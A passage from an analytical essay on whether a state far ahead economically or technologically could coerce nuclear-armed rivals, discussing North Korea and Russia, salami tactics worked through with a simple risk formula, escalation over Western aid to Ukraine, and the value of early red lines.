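Outside help matters too. North Korea has sent Russia troops and munitions in return for money, food and energy, and its economy grew by more than 3 per cent for the third year running in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). If one country had outgrown all the others, its rivals might have no rich partner left to turn to. The leader might also have technology decades ahead of theirs.

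Russia and North Korea are good evidence that a rival's greater wealth alone seldom makes a nuclear state surrender its territory, its government or its weapons, but they are much weaker evidence about other disputes. A richer state may win a dispute over a trade agreement, a distant ally or a technical standard because the weaker one would rather lose than risk a nuclear war. The weaker state partly decides which of its interests are vital. An American government might see a conflict over Taiwan as a regional dispute, while China's government regards the island as part of its own territory.

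### Gains too small to justify a nuclear war

A patient leader might be able to take what a rival values in small steps instead of demanding surrender, an approach strategists call "salami tactics". Suppose a rival would lose 100 cities in a nuclear war and values its independence as much as 50 cities. By the earlier formula, V/(V + C), it should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 33 per cent to save its independence. If the leader instead takes that independence in 50 steps, each worth one city, the rival should accept a risk of only about 1 per cent to stop any one of them. A rival that considered each step separately could lose its independence without ever having a good enough reason to fight.

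Western support for Ukraine developed in a similar way. Russia warned Ukraine's supporters against sending tanks, sending long-range missiles, and allowing strikes on Russian territory with Western weapons. They eventually did all three, but slowly, partly out of fear of escalation, and they never sent their own armies to fight.

The weaker state can respond by setting a red line early and treating the first step across it as an attack on everything beyond. In the example, suppose it has lost ten slices and believes the other 40 will follow. Defending all 40 justifies a risk of up to 29 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. The leader has to believe this too, so the line should be easy to see and the weaker state should not have let others cross it before. An invasion or a naval blockade is a much clearer violation than a gradual loss of trade.

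The rival's most important red lines might be those that protect its ability to retaliate. It could threaten to attack sensors placed in its submarines' patrol areas, or interceptors in orbit beyond an agreed number. These threats would be easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war at once. They would also work better early, while the leader could still stop without dismantling a finished system. Similarly, in Sytsma's simulations, mild measures against the leader worked better than strong ones taken after the gap had widened.

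A red line against economic growth itself would be almost impossible to enforce. The leader could pull ahead without attacking anyone or breaking any agreement, and few governments would believe a rival's threat to start a nuclear war because the leader's factories were expanding too quickly. A rival that couldn't keep up would have to obtain the technology, find richer allies, or risk sabotaging the leader or launching a preventive attack.
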